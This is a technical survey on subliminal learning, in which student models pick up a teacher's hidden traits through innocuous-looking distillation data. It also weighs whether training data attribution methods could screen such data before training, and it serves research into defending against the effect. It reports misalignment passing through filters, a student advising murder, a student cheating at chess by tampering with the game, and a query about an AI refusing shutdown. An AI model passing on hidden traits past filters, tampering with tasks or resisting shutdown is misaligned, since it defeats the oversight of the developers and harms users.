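# Using training data attribution to predict covert trait transfer before distillation

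## Distillation, hidden traits and the idea of screening a teacher's outputs

Subliminal learning occurs when a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from training data that has no apparent connection to that trait. In the standard example, a language model that likes owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists comes to name the owl as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) described and named the effect, and Nature published a version of the paper in April 2026. The finding matters because AI developers routinely train models on text that other models wrote and rely on filters to keep bad material out, but a filter that searches for mentions of owls would not flag the lists of numbers.

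Training data attribution methods estimate how much each training example changes a chosen behaviour of the trained model. Researchers mostly use them after training, to explain what a model has learned. They could also be used to score a teacher's outputs before any student trains on them, and flag the ones that would pass on the trait. Whether that can work depends on how a student learns from a teacher.

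### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. At every position it computes one number, a logit, for each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in a small model). A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. To write, the model draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

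Training minimizes a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the data. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Each training step moves the weights a short way against the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the gradient from a small batch of examples unchanged, while adaptive optimizers such as Adam rescale it separately for each weight.

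Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + (α/r)BA, where B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension (the rank) and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

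Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher, usually from either text sampled from the teacher or the teacher's full token probabilities. Suppose the teacher has generated "285, 574," and gives 384 a 30% chance of coming next and 912 a 25% chance, and 384 is sampled. A student trained on sampled text gets only the 384, and its loss for that token is −log q(384), where q is the student's probability. It can learn that 912 was also likely only from other examples. A student trained on full token probabilities gets the whole distribution p, and its loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all tokens v of p(v) log[p(v)/q(v)], which is zero only when the two distributions match.

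The second method gives the student much more information about the teacher, and sometimes this decides whether anything transfers. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes three of the original authors, used a teacher trained to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. Students trained on the teacher's continuations of word lists and its answers to ordinary instructions, with digits and task words filtered out. A student that saw the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position explained 38% of the variance in the random network's outputs, compared with 27% for a simple linear fit. The student that saw only sampled text explained none of the variance, though it learned the answer format.

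In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities for it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method passed on misalignment more strongly than training on text sampled from the teacher. It is also harder to screen, because there is no teacher-written dataset to inspect beforehand.

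### The original experiments

Cloud and colleagues made a teacher by giving a model a trait, either with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) or by fine-tuning. The teacher then answered prompts unrelated to the trait. The researchers filtered the answers, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model on what remained, and tested that student for the trait. In the best-known runs, both teacher and student were GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. According to *Subliminal Learning*, Graphcore Research's summary of the paper, the filter allowed completions to contain only one to ten whole numbers between 0 and 999.

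The student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The control student is a better comparison than the untrained model because any fine-tuning can shift a model's preferences. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that even data from a teacher without a preference shifts them.

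The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code or chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering. The researchers also filtered two datasets produced by misaligned teachers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from one. The other contained reasoning about mathematics problems, and they kept only traces that reached the right answer and looked aligned. Students trained on either dataset still became misaligned. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from a student's advice to a user who had had enough of her husband.

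Askin and colleagues report fuller before-and-after figures for misalignment, from experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. The starting model gave misaligned but coherent answers 6.7% of the time on average, and the misaligned teachers 83.3%. The teachers then answered harmless questions on many topics, and a second model filtered out anything suspect. Students trained on the sampled text reached 57.6%, and students trained on the teacher's full probabilities reached 71.5%. When the teachers answered mathematics problems instead, the rate for students trained on sampled text fell to 25.6%, even though there were more than six times as many examples. The choice of prompts therefore affects how much misalignment transfers. These datasets are a less clean test than datasets of numbers because they are ordinary prose, where faint traces of a bad attitude may survive a filter.

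Cloud and colleagues checked whether the original filters had missed signs of the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify the data, and they tried in-context learning, which here means putting the teacher's outputs into a model's prompt, with no training, to see whether the trait would appear. Neither method detected the traits reliably. The researchers also read many examples themselves and saw no sign of the traits.

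In the discussion under the forum version of the paper, Cloud and colleagues say they could not transfer wealth-seeking. They add that a student trained on numbers from an owl-loving teacher might start to like other birds too, and they guessed that a long password would not transfer. Dubiński and colleagues have since shown transfer for a much wider range of traits. In one of their tests, a teacher that cheated at chess by tampering with the game wrote only number sequences for the student. The student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before fine-tuning.

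Subliminal learning is easy to confuse with emergent misalignment, partly because researchers often use emergent misalignment to create the teachers for subliminal learning experiments. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on narrow, flawed data. Nature Asia's *Misaligned LLMs may spread bad behaviour across tasks* (2026) summarises the experiment that gave it its name. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, and the model then gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, up from 0%. A competent programmer who read that training data would find the security holes, whereas the data in subliminal learning contains no flaw that a reader could find. Picking out insecure code is therefore an easier test of an attribution method than picking out the number sequences that transmit a preference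 for owls.

### How robust the effect is

As first reported, the effect required the teacher and student to share a base model. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, and Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the two models probably deriving from the same earlier model. The requirement also fits their theorem about a single small training step, which assumes that both models start from the same weights.

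Later work found that a shared base model is not strictly required, though it remains the case in which large effects are normal. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small open models that differ in known ways, and counted how often a student's probability for the target animal exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student started from the same Pythia model, this happened in 97% of runs, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed both in their initial weights and in the order of their pretraining data, it happened in 19% of runs, and the median gain among those was 0.8 points, although one run in that group gained 61.1 points.

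Transfer between unrelated models is stronger when the data are ordinary text. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that short answers from a Gemma model with a hidden fondness for Catholicism, Stalin or New York shifted students from other model families towards the same preference, even after the answers were heavily filtered. The post acknowledges that this is not strictly subliminal. For example, the Catholic-leaning teacher answered "gold" when asked for a colour that describes joy.

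The effect also depends on context. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves and varied the system prompt. With Qwen's default prompt in both training and testing, the best student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers. When tested with an empty prompt, the same student mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% baseline. Students trained under a prompt that introduced the model as ChatGPT reached 97.9% when tested under that prompt and about 1% under Qwen's default. An auditor who tests a student under a different system prompt from the one used in training could easily miss the trait.

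Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students on 10,000 number sequences at a range of LoRA ranks. Transfer was weak at very low ranks, peaked at intermediate ones (rank 8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and weakened again at high ones. They saw no transfer under full fine-tuning, and concluded that the effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity. They also saw no transfer under full fine-tuning, and thought that an adaptive optimizer was necessary as well.

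In the main reply, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues pointed out that Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for all ranks, although low ranks need a much larger one. They reproduced the inverted U, but when they tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time and a fully fine-tuned student 3%. With 500,000 different examples, students at every rank they tried acquired the preference strongly, as did fully fine-tuned students. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect. Tang and colleagues separately obtained transfer under full fine-tuning with plain SGD in a 160-million-parameter model, which also contradicts the claim about optimizers.

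LoRA is therefore not the cause, though Nief and colleagues were right that full fine-tuning passes on little or nothing with a few tens of thousands of examples, the scale they tested. Feng and colleagues also chose, for each rank, the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer among students that still wrote coherently, so their figures are close to a worst case. They interpret the whole pattern as an effect of regularization, meaning anything that holds a model to simpler changes. Low rank, penalties on the size of the weight changes and more varied data all do this, and all increased transfer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, by contrast, reports that a penalty on departing from the base model's predictions, strongest at the start of training and then relaxed, substantially reduced transfer. The penalties differ in what they restrain and when, and nobody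 has yet reconciled the two results.

### Six premises for a screen

The outputs in these experiments contain no sign of the trait that a content filter could detect. A gradient-based score estimates which way training on an output would push the weights, regardless of the output's meaning, so it could in principle flag a list of numbers that looks harmless to any reader.

A developer could use such a score to predict whether a dataset as a whole will pass on a trait, and then discard the dataset or change the teacher. The developer could also use it to identify which outputs to remove and keep the rest, which is more useful but harder.

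Tests of such scores often use two statistics. Spearman correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when they have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen harmful example above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

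The full case for screening out individual outputs rests on six premises:

1. A score computed before training tracks what training will do. The auditor has the data and the base model, but no trained student. Feng and colleagues' cat numbers produced a 3% student or an 87% student depending on the training settings, and a score that takes no account of those settings has to give the same forecast for both. It might still rank datasets correctly for one fixed recipe. Timing is a further difficulty, since *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* found that traits can spike and then reverse in the course of training.

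2. The trait rides on identifiable outputs. If each of 10,000 number sequences contributes a sliver of the owl preference, there are no culprits to find. The failure of human readers to spot any does not settle the matter, because a signal can sit in a few sequences and still be invisible to a person.

3. Scores rank examples as retraining would. The direct way to learn what an example does is to leave it out, train again and measure the difference. Attribution scores approximate that experiment without running it, and the approximation may be poor in a network with billions of weights.

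4. Removing the flagged outputs stops the transfer. This can fail even if the ranking is perfect, because the examples that stay behind may be enough. In Feng and colleagues' tests the lowest-rank students acquired the cat preference from 10,000 examples as well as from 25,800. For a student like that, deleting a typical half of the larger set would achieve little, and a screen has to find examples that matter far more than the average one.

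5. The auditor can name the trait. Attribution needs a query, a measurable behaviour whose causes are in question, such as the probability of answering "owl". The researcher who planted the owl knows what to ask. A developer with a new teacher usually does not, and a good guess may still be slightly off: in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, students trained on pro-Stalin data often ended up admiring Lenin.

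6. Scoring is cheaper than training a trial student and testing it. The rival method is to fine-tune a small student on the data and question it. In Feng and colleagues' setup, one pass through 10,000 number sequences takes about 150 training steps, and the result is a measurement of the student's behaviour instead of a prediction. At that size, a screen has very little cost to undercut.

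## How influence functions, TracIn and gradient similarity score a training example

Influence functions, TracIn and gradient similarity all combine the same two gradients. The gradient of the training loss on an example gives the direction in which the weights would move if the model trained on it. The gradient of the query gives the rate at which the behaviour would change as the weights move. An example gets a high score when training on it would move the weights in a direction that strengthens the behaviour. The methods differ in how they treat the rest of training, and these differences can change which example ranks first.

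### Turning a trait into a query

A query must be a number that changes smoothly with the weights, so that it has a gradient. For a student's favourite animal, the query can be the log-probability that the student answers "owl", rather than the answer itself. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied how often models decline to answer unanswerable questions. Their query was the average log-probability of suitable responses to 300 such questions.

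The log-probability of one answer depends on the trait and on everything else that makes the answer likely. Training on data full of short completions, for example, might raise the probability of "owl" just by making one-word answers more common. Subtracting the log-probability of a comparison answer removes much of this effect. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used a similar subtraction in *Under the Influence*, a study of grammar and factual knowledge. They took a training sentence's score for a correct test sentence and subtracted its score for a nearly identical incorrect one. For an animal preference, the counterpart would be the log-probability of "owl" minus the average for other animals.

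No single answer captures misalignment, so Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used many answers to study emergent misalignment in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions from a misaligned model and had a second model grade them. They weighted each answer's gradient by how far its grade was above or below the average for that question. Aligned and misaligned answers therefore pull the query gradient in opposite directions, and features they share, such as the use of English, largely cancel.

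Below, f is a query that grows as the trait gets stronger, and a positive score means training on the example should strengthen the trait. Papers that use the loss on a test answer as the query get the opposite sign, and some reverse it again because they measure the effect of removing an example.

### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions come from 1970s robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. They estimate what would happen if one training example counted for slightly more. The derivation below follows *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023).

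Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples and θ* the weights that minimize it. Give one example, z, a little extra weight ε, so that training now minimizes J(θ) + εL(z, θ), and call the new optimum θ(ε). At an optimum the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Now differentiate with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The first term changes because the optimum moves, and it contributes H(dθ/dε), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The second term contributes ∇L(z, θ*). So H(dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, which rearranges to

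dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

This is the rate at which the optimum moves as the example gains weight. The chain rule converts it into a rate of change of the query:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Multiplying by 1/N predicts the effect of adding another copy of the example, and multiplying by −1/N predicts the effect of removing it.

The formula has a minus sign because training moves the weights against the gradient. The inverse Hessian accounts for how moving the weights affects the fit to the other examples. In directions where the loss curves steeply, a small movement makes the model fit those examples much worse, so the optimum barely shifts, while a gradient of the same size shifts it much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

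For example, suppose a model's only weight is an estimate fitted to nine measurements with a mean of 5, and the loss is half the squared error. The optimal weight is the mean, and H is 1. A new measurement of 15 has the gradient 5 − 15 = −10, so the formula predicts that adding it will raise the estimate by 10/9, or about 1.11. The new mean is 60/10 = 6, so the actual rise is 1. The prediction is too high because the formula extrapolates linearly from ε = 0 to ε = 1/9, and the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

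### What the formula estimates when its assumptions fail

The derivation depends on three assumptions. Training must have converged, because the first equation sets the gradient to zero. The optimum must be unique, with positive curvature in every direction, or H may have no inverse. The change must be small enough for a linear approximation to be accurate.

Large neural networks break the first two assumptions. Developers usually stop training before it converges, to save money or avoid overfitting. A network with more weights than examples also has many equally good optima, and moving between them leaves the loss unchanged, so the curvature in those directions is zero. Away from an optimum, the curvature can be negative, and the formula then gives the wrong sign for that direction.

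Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch between influence estimates and actual retraining to five sources:

- **Warm-start gap.** The formula describes a model that continues from its current weights, but retraining starts afresh and may reach a different optimum.
- **Proximity gap.** To make the inverse exist, practitioners add a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. This damping is equivalent to penalizing movement away from the current weights.
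- **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, more training would change the model even with the dataset intact.
- **Linearization error.** The true response to a finite change is curved.
- **Solver error.** Software only approximates the inverse.

Bae and colleagues measured each of the five sources of difference between the usual calculation and retraining, in models ranging from logistic regression to image networks and a two-layer transformer. All five were small in logistic regression, but in the neural networks the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps accounted for most of the difference. They concluded that the usual calculation is a fairly accurate estimate of something other than retraining, which they named the proximal Bregman response function.

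To define it, take the trained weights θˢ, converged or not, and look for the weights θ that minimize

D(θ, θˢ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The term D measures how far the predictions on the training data have moved from those of θˢ. It is an average of Bregman divergences: the loss at the new outputs, minus the loss at the old outputs, minus the part of the difference that a straight line would predict. With the usual language-model loss, this amounts to training on the model's own earlier predictions in place of the true next tokens. When ε is zero, θˢ itself is the optimum, so convergence no longer matters, and the λ term makes that optimum unique. Repeating the derivation gives

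influence of z on f = −∇f(θˢ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

Here G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, which measures curvature as if the network's outputs depended linearly on its weights. It has no negative curvature if the loss is convex in the outputs, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists cross-entropy as one such loss. *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that the damped formula gives the exact influence for this proximal objective, not just an approximation to the classical influence.

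Influence functions therefore estimate how the query would change if the current model were trained on one more example while its other predictions and its weights stayed close to their current values. For one small image classifier, Bae and colleagues' influence estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with this proximal response and −0.55 with the effect of retraining from scratch.

A base model has never trained on the teacher's outputs, so it is not at an optimum for them and the classical formula does not apply. The proximal version does, but the auditor has to choose the text on which to compute G, which determines the predictions the hypothetical model is trained to preserve. The proximal version also still assumes a small change, whereas a student trains on thousands of outputs together. Bae and colleagues saw the linearization error rise sharply as they removed more examples at once.

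### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

The curvature matrix G has a row and a column for every weight, so its block for a single 4,000 by 4,000 layer has 256 trillion entries. The matrix for a whole network is too large to store, let alone invert.

There are usually few queries and many examples, so it takes less computation to multiply each query's gradient by the inverse curvature once and then take the dot product of the result with each example's gradient. An older algorithm called LiSSA multiplies by the inverse curvature through repeated approximation. It often needs thousands of rounds, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every new query.

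K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) takes advantage of the structure of a layer. A layer multiplies an input vector a by a weight matrix W to produce s = Wa. For one token, the gradient with respect to W is the outer product δaᵀ, where δ is the gradient with respect to s. K-FAC makes two simplifications:

1. It ignores interactions between layers, so the full matrix splits into one block per layer.
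2. It treats a and δ as statistically independent. Each block then becomes the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices: A, the average of aaᵀ, and S, the average of δδᵀ.

For the 4,000 by 4,000 layer, A and S have 16 million entries each. Applying the inverse to a query gradient V, arranged as a matrix, also takes little compute, because it only requires computing S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

EK-FAC corrects the eigenvalues used in K-FAC. K-FAC gives each layer a set of principal directions and estimates the curvature along each one by multiplying an eigenvalue of A by an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC keeps these directions but measures the curvature along each from actual gradients. Damping then only requires adding λ to each measured value. For language models, Grosse and colleagues fitted A and S as if the tokens in a sequence were independent. They used gradients of whole sequences for the correction,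 which partly makes up for that false assumption.

Some error remains however much data goes into the fit, because the factored form is itself a source of bias, as Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They avoid the curvature matrix altogether by randomly varying the weights near their trained values and recording the losses on examples and queries. An example gets a positive score if the query tends to rise when the example's loss falls. To first order this reproduces the damped influence function, though properly sampling the weights around a large network's trained values is also difficult. Sindlinger and colleagues found no clear benefit from the eigenvalue correction and used plain K-FAC. They also tested TrackStar, which estimates curvature from the correlations between compressed gradients.

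### The first use on large language models

Before 2023, the largest network anyone had analysed with influence functions was an image model with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They searched for the pretraining text that most increased the log-probability of a completion given its prompt. They calculated influence using only the weights in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which make up most of a transformer's parameters, and held the attention weights fixed.

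The pretraining corpus was too large to score completely, so one method scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query. Another scored a sample of at least 10 million unfiltered sequences and shared the computation across many queries. It compressed the query gradients so that hundreds would fit in memory. Only the unfiltered method could screen for covert transfer, because a training example such as a list of numbers shares no words with a question about owls.

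The best-known query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential training sequences shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but had little to do with it. One was a news report on a coalition government. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they included a science-fiction scene about a lonely ship's computer and a story about a man close to death in a desert. In general, the most influential sequences for larger models were related to the query in theme, and the same was true for programming, mathematics and text in other languages. Oddly, a training sequence had almost no influence unless the phrase related to the prompt came before the phrase related to the completion.

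Influence was spread across many sequences. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. A score of 1 means that an extra copy of the sequence would multiply the completion's probability by about 2.7. No sequence reached 1 for any of the eight queries the authors plotted. They concluded that the model had learned these completions from many examples together, which is discouraging for a screen meant to find a few responsible examples.

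Grosse and colleagues studied pretrained models and listed fine-tuning as future work. They also judged methods by whether the top results looked relevant, noting that the top sequences from EK-FAC had a noticeable relationship to the query while those from plain gradient dot products did not. An auditor cannot check a ranking this way in subliminal learning, because the examples that matter have no visible relationship to the trait.

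### Deriving TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which follows training step by step and adds up the changes in the query at the steps that used the example. TracIn does not require the model to have reached an optimum.

Suppose a training step on example z moves the weights from θₜ to θₜ₊₁. If the step is small, the change in the query is approximately

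f(θₜ₊₁) − f(θₜ) ≈ ∇f(θₜ)·(θₜ₊₁ − θₜ)

Under plain SGD with learning rate ηₜ, a step on z moves the parameters by −ηₜ∇L(z, θₜ), so f changes by about −ηₜ∇f(θₜ)·∇L(z, θₜ). If the step used a batch of b examples, the update averages their gradients, so each example contributes 1/b of this amount. The TracIn score of z is the sum of its contributions over every step that used it.

That would require the weights at every step. Developers usually save only occasional checkpoints, so the practical version adds up the same product at k of them:

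TracIn(z) = −Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇f(θᵢ)·∇L(z, θᵢ)

This version assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints, at a constant learning rate. Pruthi and colleagues recommend checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily. They advise against using checkpoints from the very start of training, when the loss fluctuates, or from the end, when the gradients are tiny.

If the scores used exact changes instead of first-order approximations, the scores of all the training examples would sum to the total change in the query during training. This is useful for predicting whether a whole dataset will pass on a trait. Influence functions lack this property because the gradients of the training examples cancel at an optimum, so the influence scores sum to zero.

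The two methods also treat duplicates differently. If a dataset contains two copies of an example, removing one may change nothing because the other remains, so an exact leave-one-out score would be near zero for both. TracIn gives both a high score because both moved the weights. Thousands of similar number sequences from one teacher could well behave like near-copies.

TracIn's main omission is the effect of later training. A step changes the weights, and every subsequent step then starts from a slightly different place. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, analyse a fuller formula that carries the change forward. For an example used at step t of a run that ends at step T, it is

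−ηₜ ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) … (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁)] ∇L(z, θₜ)

Each factor in the brackets represents one later step. In a direction with curvature h, a step at learning rate η multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh, so the displacement shrinks quickly where curvature is high and persists where it is low. TracIn drops the brackets and uses the query gradient at the same point in training as the example gradient. The formula with the brackets is still a first-order approximation, and Deng and colleagues found that its error grows with the learning rate and the number of remaining steps.

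### Gradient similarity at a single set of weights

Gradient similarity compares the two gradients at one set of weights. The dot-product version is the same as TracIn with a single checkpoint, apart from the constant learning rate. It is also the same as an influence function with the curvature matrix replaced by the identity, which assumes the loss has the same curvature in every direction.

Pruthi and colleagues describe a shortcut that helps explain how a list of numbers could score highly on a question about owls. A layer's gradient for one token is the outer product δaᵀ, so the dot product of two such gradients is (δ·δ′)(a·a′). The layer therefore contributes only if the two tokens produce similar input vectors and require similar changes in the output. Neither condition requires the tokens to look alike. For longer texts, the contribution is summed over all pairs of tokens, one from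 each text, so a weak but consistent overlap can add up.

The cosine divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so it ignores their size. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), who developed the data-selection method *LESS*, explain that when the loss on an example is averaged over its tokens, the gradients of individual tokens partly cancel, so longer completions tend to have smaller gradients. The dot product then favours short completions, and in their tests it chose markedly worse fine-tuning data than the cosine. Cloud and colleagues' number sequences also varied in length, so a similar bias could arise there. A few examples with unusually large gradients can also dominate every dot-product ranking. Pruthi and colleagues found that examples their model had misclassified appeared near the top or bottom of the ranking for many different queries.

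The cosine also has a drawback, because it discards the size of the gradient, and in ordinary training an example with a large gradient moves the weights further.

### A worked example

For example, a model might have two weights and a query gradient of (1, 1), so increasing either weight strengthens the trait equally. The curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. Examples A, B and C would push the weights by (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). These pushes are the negatives of the loss gradients, so the minus signs in the formulas above disappear.

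| Example | Push on the weights | Dot product | Cosine | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | **2.0** | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.71 | **2.0** |
| C | (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | **1.0** | 1.35 |

The dot product ranks A first because A's push is the largest. The cosine ranks C first because C points in exactly the query gradient's direction, although its push is less than half as long as A's. The influence function divides each part of the push by the curvature before comparing it with the query. A's score becomes 2/4 = 0.5, because changing the first weight sharply raises the loss on the rest of the data. B's becomes 1/0.5 = 2, because changing the second weight raises that loss only slightly. *Steering by Influence* describes the same correction as favouring influence on a specific concept over directions that disturb the model broadly.

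The dot product ranks examples by their effect after brief training, while the influence function ranks them by their effect after long training. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic with these curvatures, the learning rate is 0.01, and the extra example pushes on the weights at every step. After n steps, its effect in a direction with curvature h is its push multiplied by [1 − (1 − 0.01h)ⁿ]/h. After 10 steps, the effects on the query are 0.17 for A, 0.11 for C and 0.10 for B, which matches the dot-product ranking. After 100 steps, they are 0.79 for B, 0.62 for C and 0.49 for A, which matches the influence ranking. As n grows, the effects approach the scores in the table's last column. The examples most responsible for a trait can therefore differ between a student trained briefly and one trained for a long time.

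Damping, which adds a constant λ to both curvatures, has a similar effect. A then scores 2/(4 + λ) and B scores 1/(0.5 + λ). The two tie at λ = 3, and A scores higher above that. Researchers often choose λ for numerical convenience, but the choice can change which output a screen would remove.

### Correcting for the Adam optimizer

The influence function assumes no particular optimizer, because its derivation depends on the optimum and not on the steps that lead there. TracIn and the fuller formula that carries each change forward follow the training steps, and as written above they assume plain SGD. Developers usually fine-tune language models with Adam or its variant AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. It moves the weight in proportion to m/√v, with a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by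 zero. Adam therefore takes larger steps than SGD would for weights whose gradients are usually small.

In LESS, Xia and colleagues replace the example's gradient with the update Adam would make and leave the query gradient unchanged. Their score is the cosine between the two, multiplied by the learning rate and summed over checkpoints. *dattri-LLM* (2026), which presents a software library for attribution, describes LESS as TracIn with Adam-adjusted gradients and a cosine. TracIn is exact for SGD only in the limit of very small steps and, as Deng and colleagues' formula shows, only if one ignores the effect of each step on later ones. *OptiSelect* (2026) therefore overstates TracIn's accuracy when it calls the method exact for SGD.

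The correction also changes the rankings. At the first step Adam has no history, so m/√v is the gradient divided by its own size, and every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the same amount. In the worked example, A's push becomes (1, 0), B's stays at (0, 1) and C's becomes (1, 1). The dot products are then 1, 1 and 2, so C now ranks first instead of A. In real training, Adam uses the average gradient of a batch, so an example's effect also depends on the other examples in its batch.

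Later in training, m and v depend on all the data the model has seen. Xia and colleagues recognized that this makes data selection circular, because the scores depend on checkpoints and running averages that themselves depend on the selected data. They therefore trained for four epochs on a random 5% of the data and took the checkpoints and running averages from that warm-up run. Skipping the warm-up gave worse results.

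Even this treats each step in isolation. Deng and colleagues derived a version that follows a change in one gradient through m, v and the weights to the end of training. In their main comparisons, it raised the rank correlation with the true effects by 10% to more than 300%. But it needs a record of the training run, so it can score data only for a student that has already been trained.

### Compressing gradients by random projection

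Storing a full gradient for every example is impractical, so random projection multiplies each gradient by the same random matrix to produce a much shorter vector. On average, the dot product of two compressed gradients equals the dot product of the originals. Xia and colleagues kept 8,192 numbers per example. Paulo and colleagues used 256 for each part of the network that LoRA modifies.

The results are right on average but vary individually. For two unrelated gradients, the error in the cosine is roughly one divided by the square root of the compressed length, or about 0.011 when the compressed gradient has 8,192 numbers. If the true similarity between a number sequence and a query about owls is much smaller than that, the error will hide it.

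Random projection is harder to justify for scores that involve inverse curvature. The standard justification, the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, guarantees that compression approximately preserves distances between vectors. *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) shows that this is not enough to keep influence scores accurate, because compression also changes the matrix that the method inverts. Without damping, the compressed vectors need at least as many dimensions as the rank of the curvature matrix, which in a large network is often close to the number of training examples. For 10,000 number sequences, 8,192 dimensions could be too few.

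With damping, the requirement depends on the effective dimension, which is the sum of h/(h + λ) over all directions, where h is the curvature in a direction and λ is the damping strength. A direction adds nearly one to the sum if its curvature is much larger than λ and nearly zero if it is much smaller, so the effective dimension can be far below the rank.

Hu and colleagues also describe an error they call leakage. Part of the query gradient may be orthogonal to every training example's gradient. That part adds nothing to the exact score, but after compression it can overlap by chance with the training gradients and distort the score. Leakage could be a particular problem in tests for subliminal learning, because a query about animals has little in common with training data made up of lists of numbers.

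### What exists before the student is trained

Before training begins, an auditor can use the base model's weights to compute the gradient of every output, the gradient of a query and the curvature on any chosen text. The auditor usually has the teacher's weights too. Later checkpoints and Adam's running averages do not exist yet, so the scores must come from the base model, the teacher or a trial student.

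At the base model, TracIn has only one checkpoint, so it reduces to the gradient dot product. Pruthi and colleagues accept scoring an example the model never trained on, as long as one reads the score as the effect the example would have had at that checkpoint. Their warning about early checkpoints probably matters less here, because they trained networks from scratch, whereas a base model's loss has already settled.

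In the usual LoRA set-up, the matrix B starts at zero, so changing A has no effect on the model and A's gradient is zero. Only B has a gradient at the start, and it depends on the random initial values of A, so two auditors who use different random seeds will get somewhat different scores for the same output.

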